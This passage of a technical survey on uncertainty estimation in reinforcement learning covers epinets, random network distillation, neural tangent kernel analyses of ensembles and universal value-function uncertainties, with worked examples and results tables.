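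All of these experiments used bandits, in which actions have no later consequences, so they do not test value uncertainty. Whether a hypermodel passes uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones depends on the training target. If the network with index $z$ trains towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a';z)$, which uses the same index, each index behaves like an ensemble member with its own target. If the agent draws a new index for the target, the spread disappears for the same reason as in noisy networks.

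The original method is also very hard to use on Atari, according to *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024), because generating all the weights of a large network takes so many parameters and makes training so difficult. The paper, which proposes a competing agent, also reports that a related method, HyperDQN, struggled on DeepSea but explored well elsewhere.

### Epistemic neural networks

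A simpler design gives the index to the network as an extra input. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) defines an epistemic neural network as a network $f(x,z)$ and a distribution over the index $z$. Averaging the outputs over many draws of $z$ gives an ordinary prediction, and their variation represents epistemic uncertainty. This definition includes ensembles and hypermodels.

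The best-known version, the epinet, is a small addition to an existing network. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) explains how it works. The base network makes its prediction $f(x)$ as usual. The epinet takes the features from the base network's last layer, $\tilde x$, joins them to the index and passes them through a small trainable network $g$ and a fixed random network $g^P$. Both output a vector of the same length as the index, and the final prediction is

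$$f(x) + \left(g(\tilde x,z) + g^P(\tilde x,z)\right)^\top z.$$

The fixed network plays the same role as the prior functions in an ensemble, so the predictions for different indices should agree where there are data and vary elsewhere.

Researchers often evaluate these networks by their joint predictions, which assign a probability to several outcomes together. For example, suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both coins have a one-half chance of landing heads on a single toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is a quarter for the fair coin and a half for the other. Only the joint prediction shows that one toss of the second coin would reveal how it will always land.

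*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compared methods on problems generated by random neural networks. Most methods were statistically indistinguishable from a well-tuned ordinary network when they predicted one outcome at a time. On joint predictions of ten outcomes, the epinet matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. Joint prediction quality also correlated highly with performance in decision problems.

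*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) added an epinet with one hidden layer of 50 units to a large image classifier with frozen weights. On ImageNet, the resulting joint predictions were far better than those of ensembles with up to 100 members. The epinet's fixed part did include an ensemble of small random networks that received the image directly. These networks need no training, but the epinet still has to store and evaluate them. They may be useful because a classifier can give an unfamiliar image features like those of a familiar one, and an epinet that used only those features could not detect the difference.

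Image classification, like a bandit problem, has no later steps. In reinforcement learning, an epinet can represent value uncertainty if the prediction and the TD target use the same index, as in the loss that Diaz-Bone and colleagues analyse. The epinet's fixed prior network can then supply uncertainty at $b$, and training can pass that uncertainty back to $R$. The result also depends on the choice of prior network. In a regression test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, the predictions of an epistemic network with an ordinary random network as its prior lost almost all their spread in the gaps between groups of data points. According to Wahab and colleagues, epinets match bootstrapped DQN with much less computation but are arguably even harder to implement.

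### Model-value inconsistency

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use no random weights or inputs. Their agent already has a model of the environment and a value function $\hat v$, and it combines them to estimate the same value in several ways. It can read off $\hat v(s)$ directly, or it can simulate $k$ steps with the model, add up the predicted rewards and use $\hat v$ for the rest:

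$$\hat v^{k}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r_i + \gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k)\Big].$$

The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of these estimates over $k = 0,1,\dots,n$. If the model and the value function were both correct, all the estimates would be equal, so disagreement means that the model or the value function is wrong.

Filos and colleagues call the set of estimates an implicit value ensemble. It needs no extra networks, and one simulated trajectory supplies all the estimates, so it takes no more computation than ordinary planning. The score is also less sensitive to irrelevant details than disagreement between models of the next state, because it compares only values. An agent can add the score to its value estimates to explore or subtract it to act cautiously. Filos and colleagues report that it helped with both, though they did not try to show that it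 outperforms an explicit ensemble.

The score reflects uncertainty beyond the next step when the agent simulates several steps. In a small grid world, Filos and colleagues left one corner state out of the training data. The disagreement spread further across the grid as they increased the number of simulated steps from 1 to 2 and then to 20.

But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the agent is in a state with an estimated value of 5. Its model predicts two steps without reward, first to a state with an estimated value of 6 and then to one with an estimated value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three estimates are 5, 5.4 and 8.1, and their standard deviation is 1.4. If further training raises the first two values to 8.1 and 9, all three estimates become 8.1 and the score falls to zero, even if the 10 was only a guess. The score is therefore zero whenever the agent's values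 are fully consistent with its model, however little data the model was trained on. It can also be zero before the agent has found any reward, if the model predicts zero reward and the value function predicts zero everywhere.

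## What the error of random network distillation measures, 2021–2026

Random network distillation began as an exploration bonus, but its error can also serve as a penalty on unfamiliar actions in offline learning. Researchers at first disagreed about whether the error could distinguish these actions from recorded ones. Later theoretical work showed that, in very wide networks, the error matches the variance of an ensemble trained on fixed labels.

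### Subtracting the bonus

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed taking an exploration bonus $b(s,a)$ and subtracting it instead of adding it. Subtracting it from the reward would achieve little, because every reward in the dataset belongs to a recorded action, whose bonus is close to zero. The harmful errors enter through the next action $a'$, which the current policy chooses and which may not be in the data. The agent therefore trains towards

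$$y = r + \gamma\,\big[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big].$$

If the values of every action were exact, both versions would produce the same policies, because the new action-values would equal the old ones plus $b$. With a fixed dataset, only the second version penalises untried actions. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) proposes a variant of the method that likewise adds the bonus to the reward during exploration and subtracts it from the next action's value in offline learning.

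The placement of the penalty matters in the $L$/$R$ example, where the agent has often taken $R$ but never the action $b$ that can follow it. For a policy that takes $b$, the target for $R$ includes 0.9 times the penalty on $b$, so $R$ loses value because $b$ is unfamiliar. But the penalty does not cover what may happen after $b$, because there are no data to train the action-value of $b$.

Rezaeifar and colleagues considered random network distillation the natural choice of bonus, but it performed poorly in their experiments. To find out why, they tested it on recordings of a simulated two-legged robot. It gave recorded actions nearly the same scores as shuffled actions, random actions and recorded actions with added noise. They suggested that random networks pick out meaningful features in images, but that the method does not extend easily to continuous control.

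The penalty was instead the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct an action given the state. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, the agent trained with this penalty averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion datasets and 42.6 on 12 datasets with a robotic hand. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers value estimates for actions outside the data, averaged 52.3 and 40.3.

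### How the state and action enter the network

In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test on the same robot and got the opposite result. Random network distillation separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. They found that the predictor in the earlier paper's published code had two fewer layers than the target network. Such a predictor may be too weak to match the target even on recorded actions, which would raise the scores of those actions too. But the earlier paper did not list its final settings, so Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm this explanation.

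Even with a score that detected unfamiliar actions, the first agent did worse than CQL because of how it used the score. When actions are continuous, an agent cannot compare them all, so it trains a second network, the actor, to output an action. The actor improves by following the gradient of the estimated value minus the penalty, so the penalty's gradient must lead towards familiar actions, even from far away.

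To isolate this problem, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value networks and trained the actor only to reduce the penalty, while keeping its actions somewhat random. A successful actor would have imitated the dataset. With the usual design, which joins the state and action into one input vector, the penalty stayed far above its level on recorded actions, and the actor sometimes moved away from them.

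The actor succeeded when the target network used feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). In this design, the action passes through the first layers alone and produces a vector of hidden values $h$. The state then determines a scale $m(s)$ and a shift $c(s)$ for each value:

$$m(s)\odot h + c(s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. In a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, the gradients of the usual design were noisy and led to the familiar actions only from nearby. With FiLM, they were smooth and pointed the right way everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the same happens in larger problems, but they did not test this directly.

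The full agent, SAC-RND, trains the predictor first and then freezes it. In a comparison of predictor designs on six datasets, joining state and action in the first layer gave an average score of 89.6, while a layer that multiplies them gave 99.9. A predictor larger than the target sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar actions too, which removed the penalty where it was needed.

The table shows average scores on the 15 locomotion datasets for which the paper reports scores for every method. The first two ensembles are the plain and diversified versions from An and colleagues, and RORL is a later ensemble method.

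| Method | Ensemble members | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | None | 70.2 |
| SAC-RND | None | 82.3 |
| Plain ensemble | Up to 500 | 82.5 |
| Diversified ensemble | Up to 50 | 82.9 |
| RORL | Up to 20 | 85.7 |

On the 15 datasets they share, SAC-RND averages 3.4 points below RORL. Nikulin and colleagues describe SAC-RND as only slightly behind, with an average of 85.2 to RORL's 85.7, but their SAC-RND average includes three extra datasets on which it scored well. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, SAC-RND averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 for the best other method without an ensemble and 83.6 for the best ensemble method.

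How much random network distillation reduces computation depends on the size of the ensemble it replaces. A million updates took 19.6 minutes, compared with 20.5 minutes for a plain ensemble of 10 and 424 minutes for one of 500. The agent also needs a suitable penalty strength, and the best values for the locomotion datasets ranged from 0.1 to 25. Nikulin and colleagues found that satisfactory results require testing at least five trained policies in the real environment, and offline learning is supposed to avoid such tests.

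### The neural tangent kernel

These experiments show that the score can detect unfamiliar actions, but not what its size means. The theory starts from the way training on one input changes a network's predictions for others. Let $f(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$. A small step of gradient descent on the squared error at an input $x'$ with label $y'$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output at another input $x$ then changes by approximately

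$$-\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,(f(x')-y'), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). $\Theta(x,x')$ is large when the same weights influence the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ in the same direction. If $\Theta(x,x')$ is 0.6 times $\Theta(x',x')$, a step that raises the output at $x'$ by 0.1 raises the output at $x$ by 0.06. If $\Theta(x,x')$ is zero, the output at $x$ does not change.

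In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that both effects vanish as the layers become infinitely wide. Because so many weights contribute to the output, each needs to change only slightly, so the gradients stay as they were at the start.

With a fixed kernel, one can calculate the trained network exactly. Suppose there is a single training input $x_1$ with label $y$, and the network starts as the random function $f_0$. After full training, its output is

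$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k\,\big[y - f_0(x_1)\big], \qquad k = \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}.$$

The network corrects its whole error at $x_1$ and applies $k$ times that correction at $x$. With many training inputs $X$, the row of coefficients $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ replaces $k$ in the same formula.

### Half the squared error

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, apply this formula to both methods. The members of an ensemble train on the same labels and differ only in their starting functions. The label adds the same amount, $ky$, to every member's output, so it cancels from the variance:

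$$\mathrm{Var}\,f_\infty(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[f_0(x) - k f_0(x_1)\big].$$

In random network distillation, the label at $x_1$ is the output of the fixed target network $g$. If the predictor starts as $u_0$, its error after training is

$$u_\infty(x) - g(x) = \big[u_0(x)-g(x)\big] - k\,\big[u_0(x_1)-g(x_1)\big].$$

This has the same form, with $u_0 - g$ in place of $f_0$. When the predictor and target have the same architecture and independent starting weights, their difference has twice the variance of either network. The expected squared error is therefore twice the ensemble variance, or

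$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_\infty(x)-g(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\,f_\infty(x).$$

One corollary in the paper omits the factor of one half, but its proof includes it, as does the theorem for several outputs.

For example, suppose the starting outputs have variance 1 everywhere, the outputs at $x$ and $x_1$ have a correlation of 0.8, and $k = 0.6$. The ensemble variance at $x$ is $1 - 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$, and the expected squared error of the predictor is 0.80. At an input unrelated to $x_1$, the values are 1 and 2, as before training. Training on familiar inputs barely changes the predictor's output on very different ones, which explains why the predictor in Burda and colleagues' digit experiment did not learn to copy its target everywhere.

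In practice, the target has several outputs, and the predictor learns to match them all. Zanger and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks these outputs behave like independent networks, even though they share hidden layers. At any given input, half the average squared error over $K$ outputs therefore has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separately trained networks. The ensemble needs the extra network because computing the sample variance also requires estimating the mean. With $K$ outputs, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/K}$, or 25% for 32 outputs and 6% for 512. Each extra output adds only a few weights, rather than a whole network as in an ensemble.

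The formulas also imply that the error at $x_1$, where $k = 1$, is zero whether the input appeared once or a thousand times in the data, so the score is not a visit count. The equivalent ensemble also has zero variance there, even if the label was very noisy, because all its members fit the same label. In practice, the bonus falls gradually over repeated visits, partly because the predictor has not finished training. This may help explain why Lobel and colleagues found that the bonus followed true counts less closely than coin-flip networks did.

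### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

Ensemble variance is not generally a Bayesian posterior variance. A Gaussian process, the Bayesian model that describes infinitely wide networks, uses one function both for its prior covariance and for how data at one input affect beliefs about another. An ensemble uses two different functions. The covariance $\kappa$ describes how the members' outputs differ before training, while the neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines how the members learn.

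Zanger and colleagues remove this mismatch by changing the target network. The NTK is a sum over weights, so it splits into a part from the last layer and a part from all earlier layers. The last layer's part equals $\kappa$, which the predictor's starting function already supplies. The target therefore has to supply a random function whose covariance is the remaining part. They construct it as

$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_\theta u_0(x)^\top \psi^*,$$

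where $\psi^*$ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers with zeros in the places of the last layer's weights. The target is thus a random combination of the predictor's own starting gradients. He and colleagues used the same idea for ensembles in 2020.

With this target, the initial error has covariance $\Theta$, and the error after training has variance

$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

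This is exactly the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its prior covariance. If $\Theta$ is 2 at both inputs and 1.2 between them, $k$ is again 0.6, and the posterior variance at $x$ is $2 - 1.2^2/2 = 1.28$, or 64% of its starting value. The ordinary ensemble kept only 40% of its starting variance, so it would show less uncertainty than the Bayesian model after the same observation.

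Each output's error is also a random draw from the posterior, shifted to have mean zero. Adding one of these errors to an estimate of the posterior mean gives the agent a sample of the whole function, as posterior sampling requires. A model with $K$ outputs provides up to $K$ independent samples, but the agent needs a separate network to estimate the mean.

The Bayesian formula can also account for label noise. If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the posterior variance at an input observed $n$ times is $1/(n+1)$, which is the ideal myopic score from the $L$/$R$ example.

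### Contextual similarity distillation

The Bayesian variance formula does not depend on any random network, but computing it directly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training input, which is infeasible for large datasets. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inversion by training a network to predict the term that contains the inverse.

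A network whose predictions start near zero and that trains on labels $y$ ends up predicting $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$ at $x$. If each training input is labeled with its similarity to a query $q$, given by $\Theta(X,q)$, the network's prediction at $q$ is the term to subtract from $\Theta(q,q)$ to get the posterior variance. In the example, with $x$ as the query, the label at $x_1$ is 1.2 and the trained network predicts $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$ at $x$. Subtracting this from 2 gives the posterior variance of 1.28.

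This would require a new network for every query, so the method adds the query as a second input, called the context. One network turns the training input into a vector $\phi(x)$, another turns the context into a vector $\psi(c)$, and the inner product of the two vectors predicts the similarity of $x$ and $c$. To save computation, the labels use only the last layer's part of the NTK. The uncertainty at a new input $x$ is the similarity of $x$ to itself minus $\phi(x)^\top\psi(x)$, and computing it takes a single pass through the model.

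The calculation is exact for one fixed query in an infinitely wide network. It becomes approximate when one model handles many queries, because training on one context affects the predictions for others. But the model needs this interaction to generalise to new queries. The contexts need no labels, so they can include altered copies of the training images or unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used.

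To test the method, Zanger and colleagues trained models on one of four small image datasets. They measured how often an image from outside the training distribution received a higher uncertainty score than one from inside it. If the scores were unrelated to this difference, that would happen 50% of the time. The results are averages over ten runs and all combinations of datasets.

| Method | Unfamiliar image scored higher |
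|---|---|
| Dropout | 85.7% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0% |
| Random network distillation | 94.4% |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.6% |
| With altered training images as contexts | 98.2% |
| With images from the test distribution as contexts | 98.6% |

The last row comes from an easier task, because the model had already seen unlabelled examples of what it was supposed to detect.

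The paper also adds the score to the reward of a Rainbow agent in three versions of a maze in the game Doom, with ten runs each. Only agents using contextual similarity distillation found the goal in every run of all three versions. Random network distillation came closest, ahead of bootstrapped DQN with prior functions. The method again used altered images as contexts, so its advantage may come partly from those images and not only from a better approximation of the variance.

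### Exact variance, wrong ensemble

The equivalence applies to an ensemble whose members all train on the same fixed labels, such as immediate rewards, which cancel from the variance. Random network distillation cannot fully replace an ensemble of value networks, whose members have different targets that do not cancel.

This calculation for the $L$/$R$ example assumes infinitely wide, fully trained networks, an untried action $b$ that is unrelated to any training input, and starting outputs with variance 1. The agent has tried $R$, so the error of random network distillation at $R$ is zero, whatever the policy does next. If the policy takes $b$, each member of a value ensemble fits a target at $R$ that includes 0.9 times its own estimate for $b$, so the ensemble's variance at $R$ is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$.

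Half the expected squared error at $b$ is 1, the correct variance for that action's immediate reward. The score is accurate at both actions, but at $R$ it still omits long-term uncertainty. More outputs would make the score more precise but would not add the missing uncertainty. The Bayesian target does not add it either, because it changes the prior but keeps the same one-step prediction problem. Contextual similarity distillation has the same limit, since its labels depend only on how similar the inputs are. In the Doom experiments, the agent learned the long-run value of the bonus by treating the score as a reward.

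An NTK analysis of TD learning, in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, leads to a different training target for the predictor.

### Evidence at practical widths

The proofs assume infinitely wide layers, a particular scaling of the weights, and training to convergence with infinitely small steps on the whole dataset. Real networks have layers of finite width and train in batches. Their kernels can change as they learn features of the task, so inputs that were dissimilar at the start can become similar. An exploring agent also keeps collecting data, while the theorems assume a fixed dataset.

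Zanger and colleagues checked the equivalence at finite widths in a small regression problem with 10 training points, 5,000 test points and three input dimensions. They compared 512 separately trained networks with one random network distillation model that had 512 outputs, and did the same for the Bayesian versions. As the networks widened, the average squared difference between the two estimates fell sharply, and the estimates also agreed in scale. They report that the trend already appeared at practical widths. But the problem was small and the networks trained on all its data at once, so the result is weak evidence about large networks that learn features from a changing stream of experience.

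The image experiments and Nikulin and colleagues' comparison with 25 value networks give some indirect support. In the image experiments, random network distillation detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble of 15. Neither tested whether the two methods' scores had the same size, and a method can rank inputs correctly without estimating a variance.

Researchers can give the target and predictor the same architecture, as the theory assumes, but SAC-RND uses FiLM in the target and a different design in the predictor. A more general theorem in the 2026 paper still describes the error when the two initial functions have different covariances, but half the squared error then need not equal the variance of any ordinary ensemble. The theory also does not address the gradient of the score with respect to the action, which determined whether the offline agent could use the score.

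## Predicting a random value function: universal value-function uncertainties, 2025–2026

Random network distillation misses uncertainty at later steps because its predictor learns a fixed random network's output for each input, regardless of what follows. In 2025, Zanger and colleagues introduced universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), which keeps both networks but treats the fixed one as a value function that the predictor must learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning. The prediction error at one action then includes the errors at later actions, so the agent doesn't need a second value function to carry novelty back from later steps to earlier ones. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger (2026) describes avoiding that second value function as the aim of the work.

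### A reward with a known value function

An agent usually receives rewards from its environment and has to find the matching value function. UVU starts with the value function and calculates the matching rewards. Let $g$ be a network with random weights that never change, which takes a state and an action as input. To be an action-value, $g$ has to satisfy the Bellman equation $g(s,a) = r + \gamma g(s',a')$, so the reward for each transition must be

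$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in $s'$.

Adding up these rewards confirms that $g$ is their value function. Let $x_t$ be the state-action pair at step $t$. The discounted sum over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[g(x_t) - \gamma\,g(x_{t+1})\big] = g(x_0) - \gamma^T g(x_T).$$

Each reward subtracts the discounted value of the next pair, and the following reward adds it back, so only the first and last terms remain. If the outputs of $g$ are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. If the episode ends, $g$ counts as zero after the final action, and the sum is exactly $g(x_0)$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $g$ is 2, −1 and 3 for the three pairs of an episode. The rewards are 2.9, −3.7 and 3, and their discounted sum is $2.9 - 3.33 + 2.43 = 2$.

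This sum is the same for every path that starts at $x_0$, so randomness in the environment adds no noise to the return.

A second network, $u$, starts from its own random weights and learns from these rewards by TD learning. The uncertainty score is the squared gap between the two networks, $\varepsilon^2 = (u-g)^2$. Writing out the training target for $u$ shows what the gap measures:

$$y = r_g + \gamma\,u(s',a') = g(s,a) + \gamma\,\varepsilon(s',a').$$

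In random network distillation, the target is $g(s,a)$ alone. UVU adds the discounted gap at the next state-action pair, so the two methods are identical when $\gamma = 0$.

If each pair has a single outcome, then once $u$ has fitted its targets, the gap satisfies $\varepsilon(s,a) = \gamma\,\varepsilon(s',a')$, which is a Bellman equation without rewards. If the data cover every pair the policy can reach, the only solution is zero, so $u$ equals $g$ on all of them. If a pair is missing from the data, nothing corrects the gap there, and training passes it back to earlier pairs.

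Two earlier methods contain the same rule. Choshen and colleagues' E-values are also value estimates for an environment without rewards, but they start at the same constant everywhere. The gap also equals what a member of an ensemble with prior functions would predict if its prior were $-g$ and every reward were zero. UVU therefore takes the part of such a member that expresses uncertainty and trains it separately from the task.

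Earlier work had also used long-term predictions to measure novelty. In 2022, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues proposed an exploration reward based on general value functions, which predict the long-run total of a signal other than the task's reward.

### A chain with an untried action

Zanger and colleagues illustrate UVU on a small chain of states. In a simplified version with four states, the data contain only action $a$, which leads to the next state from each of the first three and ends the episode from the fourth. The policy under evaluation takes $a$ in the first three states and the untried action $b$ in the fourth.

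Suppose the networks are lookup tables, so training on one pair does not affect the others, and all starting outputs are independent with variance 1. The gap between two such outputs has variance 2, so half the expected squared gap starts at 1. The table shows this quantity after training with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| State and action | Random network distillation | UVU, policy always takes $a$ | UVU, policy takes $b$ in the fourth state |
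|---|---|---|---|
| First state, $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Second state, $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Third state, $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Fourth state, $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth state, $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each step back multiplies the gap by 0.9 and its square by 0.81. If the policy always takes $a$, no path leads to $b$, so the missing data do not matter.

UVU passes back the gap, which can be positive or negative, and squares it only at the end. This matters when a policy chooses at random. If the policy picks one of two untried actions with equal probability, and their gaps are independent, the gap one step earlier is 0.9 times their average, so half its expected square is $0.81 \times 0.5 \approx 0.41$. The uncertainty Bellman equation would average the variances and give 0.81, twice the correct figure. If the two actions are similar, their gaps are correlated and cancel less, and UVU accounts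 for this too.

Zanger and colleagues compared an ensemble of 128 value networks with a single 128-output UVU model in their own chain environment. The two produced closely matching patterns of uncertainty across states and policies, and uncertainty was higher for policies more likely to take unexplored actions.

### The actions $L$ and $R$

In the $L$/$R$ example, the agent has taken $R$ 100 times and followed it with $a$ each time. Suppose the policy being evaluated takes the untried action $b$ instead. The fixed network outputs 1.5 for $R$ and −0.4 for $b$, and the second network's untrained output for $b$ is 0.8. The reward for $R$ is then $1.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.4) = 1.86$, and the training target is $1.86 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 2.58$. After training, the gap at $R$ is $2.58 - 1.5 = 1.08$, which is 0.9 times the gap of 1.2 at $b$.

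Averaged over many random starting weights, half the squared gap at $R$ is therefore 0.81, down from 1 at the start. This equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks. With a discount of 0.5, UVU gives 0.25. For a policy that takes $a$, UVU gives zero, as it does for $L$.

The correct Bayesian variances were 0.82 for $R$ followed by $b$ and 0.018 for $L$. UVU leaves out the small amount of variance that comes from estimating average rewards from 100 noisy observations. This amount is larger when data are scarce. If the agent had taken $L$ and its only successor once each, the correct variance for $L$ would be $0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.91$, but UVU would still give zero, because one transition is enough to determine the gap. Like successor uncertainties, UVU treats observed transitions as exact.

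### One network for many policies

Because the gap depends on the policy, a network that receives only a state and an action can represent the uncertainty of only one policy at a time. UVU therefore gives both networks a third input, $z$, which describes the policy. A value function with such an input is called universal, hence the method's name.

For each recorded transition, the agent chooses $a'$ with the policy that $z$ describes. In the $L$/$R$ example, $z$ could be 1 for the policy that takes $a$ and 2 for the policy that takes $b$. The 100 recorded uses of $R$ can train the network for both policies, since the outcome of $R$ does not depend on what the agent does next. For $z = 1$ the gap at $R$ shrinks to zero, and for $z = 2$ it settles at 0.9 times the gap at $b$.

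If the networks have never trained on a policy's description, the gap may be large even when the data cover everything the policy would do, because the description itself is unfamiliar. Zanger and colleagues also leave open how to find and describe a useful set of policies. They suggest taking both the policies and their descriptions from unsupervised reinforcement learning, which learns varied behaviour without task rewards.

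### TD learning in very wide networks

In the calculations so far, training on one pair has no effect on others. Real networks generalise, so training at one input also changes the output at others. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ describes this effect, and Zanger and colleagues use it to calculate what TD learning does to an infinitely wide network.

Let $X$ be the recorded inputs, each consisting of a state, an action and a policy description, and let $X'$ be the inputs that follow them under the policy. The recorded rewards are $r$, and the network starts as the random function $f_0$. After full training, its output at any input $x$ is

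$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\,\Delta^{-1}\,\big[f_0(X) - \gamma f_0(X') - r\big], \qquad \Delta = \Theta_{XX} - \gamma\,\Theta_{X'X}.$$

The square brackets contain the TD errors before training, which are the starting estimates minus their targets. $\Theta_{xX}$ determines how much a correction at each recorded input changes the output at $x$. The matrix $\Delta^{-1}$ accounts for how the corrections affect one another. The term $-\gamma\Theta_{X'X}$ in $\Delta$ does not appear in ordinary regression, but is needed here because TD targets move as the network trains.

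For example, suppose we train on a single transition from $x_1$ to $x_1'$, with $\Theta(x_1,x_1) = 2$, $\Theta(x_1',x_1) = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. A step that raises the estimate at $x_1$ by 1 also raises the estimate at $x_1'$ by 0.6, and therefore the target by 0.54. The gap between the estimate and its target shrinks by only 0.46, so closing it requires a total correction of $1/(1-0.54) \approx 2.17$ times the initial TD error.

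If $\Theta(x_1',x_1)$ were 2.4, each increase of 1 in the estimate would raise the target by 1.08, and the estimate would never catch up. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring $\Delta$ to be positive definite, which for a single transition means it is greater than zero. Zanger and colleagues note that this condition is harder to meet than the corresponding one for regression, since it depends on the discount and on which inputs follow which. They attribute the difficulty to TD learning itself, which can diverge in practice, particularly on fixed datasets. Their networks rescale internal vectors to length 1 at two points, which helps keep different inputs from influencing each other too strongly.

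Since the trained output is a linear function of the random starting outputs, it has a Gaussian distribution across starting weights. Its mean is $\Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}r$, and its variance is

$$\kappa(x,x) - 2\,\Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}\Lambda_x + \Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}\,C\,(\Delta^{-1})^\top\,\Theta_{Xx}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the covariance of the initial outputs, $\Lambda_x = \kappa(X,x) - \gamma\kappa(X',x)$ is the covariance between the initial output at $x$ and the initial TD errors, and $C$ is the covariance among those TD errors. The first term is the variance before training. The second reflects how far the corrections cancel the initial output at $x$, and the third adds the variance of the corrections themselves. Rewards affect the mean but not the variance, because every ensemble member learns from the same rewards.

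The formula describes an ensemble correctly, but the ensemble's variance is not always a sensible measure of uncertainty. In the single-transition example, suppose the starting outputs at $x_1$ and $x_1'$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. After training, the variance at $x_1$ is 1.53, so observing the transition has increased the estimated uncertainty. A Bayesian who started with the same variances and correlation and learned that the two values satisfy the Bellman equation would end with a variance of 0.79. UVU matches the ensemble here too, so it also gives 1.53.

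### From one gap to an ensemble variance

The first corollary connects the theorem to UVU. Putting $r_g$ into the formula for the second network turns the bracket into $\varepsilon_0(X) - \gamma\varepsilon_0(X')$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the gap before training. The trained gap therefore follows the same formula as a value network that starts as $\varepsilon_0$ and receives no rewards. As in random network distillation, the starting gap has twice the variance of one network's output if all the networks have the same architecture and independent starting weights. It follows that

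$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_\infty(x)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\,Q_\infty(x),$$

where the variance is taken over ensemble members trained on the same data and for the same policy.

The second corollary covers models whose $M$ outputs share hidden layers. Half the average squared gap across the outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $M+1$ separately trained value networks, as in the corresponding result for random network distillation. A model with 512 outputs should therefore be as precise as an ensemble of 513.

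This second result holds because the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent even though they share layers. The same would be true of an infinitely wide ordinary Q-network with 513 outputs. So the theory shows that many outputs can replace many networks, but not that the synthetic reward is needed to do this. In networks of practical size, shared layers make outputs less diverse, and a separate uncertainty model could have an advantage because it does not also have to fit the task's rewards. Zanger and colleagues did not compare UVU with an ensemble whose members share hidden layers.

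### Rejecting tasks in a grid world

The main test is the grid world with four coloured doors, where agents reject the tasks they are least certain about. The policy that collected the data failed at doors on the north and east walls, so to do better there, an agent has to take actions the data may not contain. The data cover the agent's first steps but have gaps at later ones.

The agent receives the layout as 35 numbers, which give its position and direction and the colour and position of each door. An episode lasts 50 steps, and after each success the agent moves to a random place. Before the episode starts, the agent finds its preferred first action for each of the six colours and measures the uncertainty of that action. It uses these uncertainties to choose which four colours to reject.

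An ordinary Q-network learns the task, while a UVU model with 512 outputs measures uncertainty. The description $z$ is the colour. For output $k$, the agent chooses the next action $a'$ with the highest $Q + \varepsilon_k$, so each output evaluates a slightly different policy, as each member of a bootstrapped ensemble does. In theory, these sums spread about 1.4 times as widely as the ensemble members, because the gap $\varepsilon_k$ has twice the members' variance.

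The table shows average returns for the best-performing policy during 100,000 training steps. "With prior" means the agent adds the distillation error to its novelty critic's output, which is the remedy for untried actions described earlier.

| Grid size | Random rejection | Random network distillation | Random network distillation with prior | Ensemble of 35 | UVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.50 | 3.94 | 10.41 | 10.58 | 10.54 |
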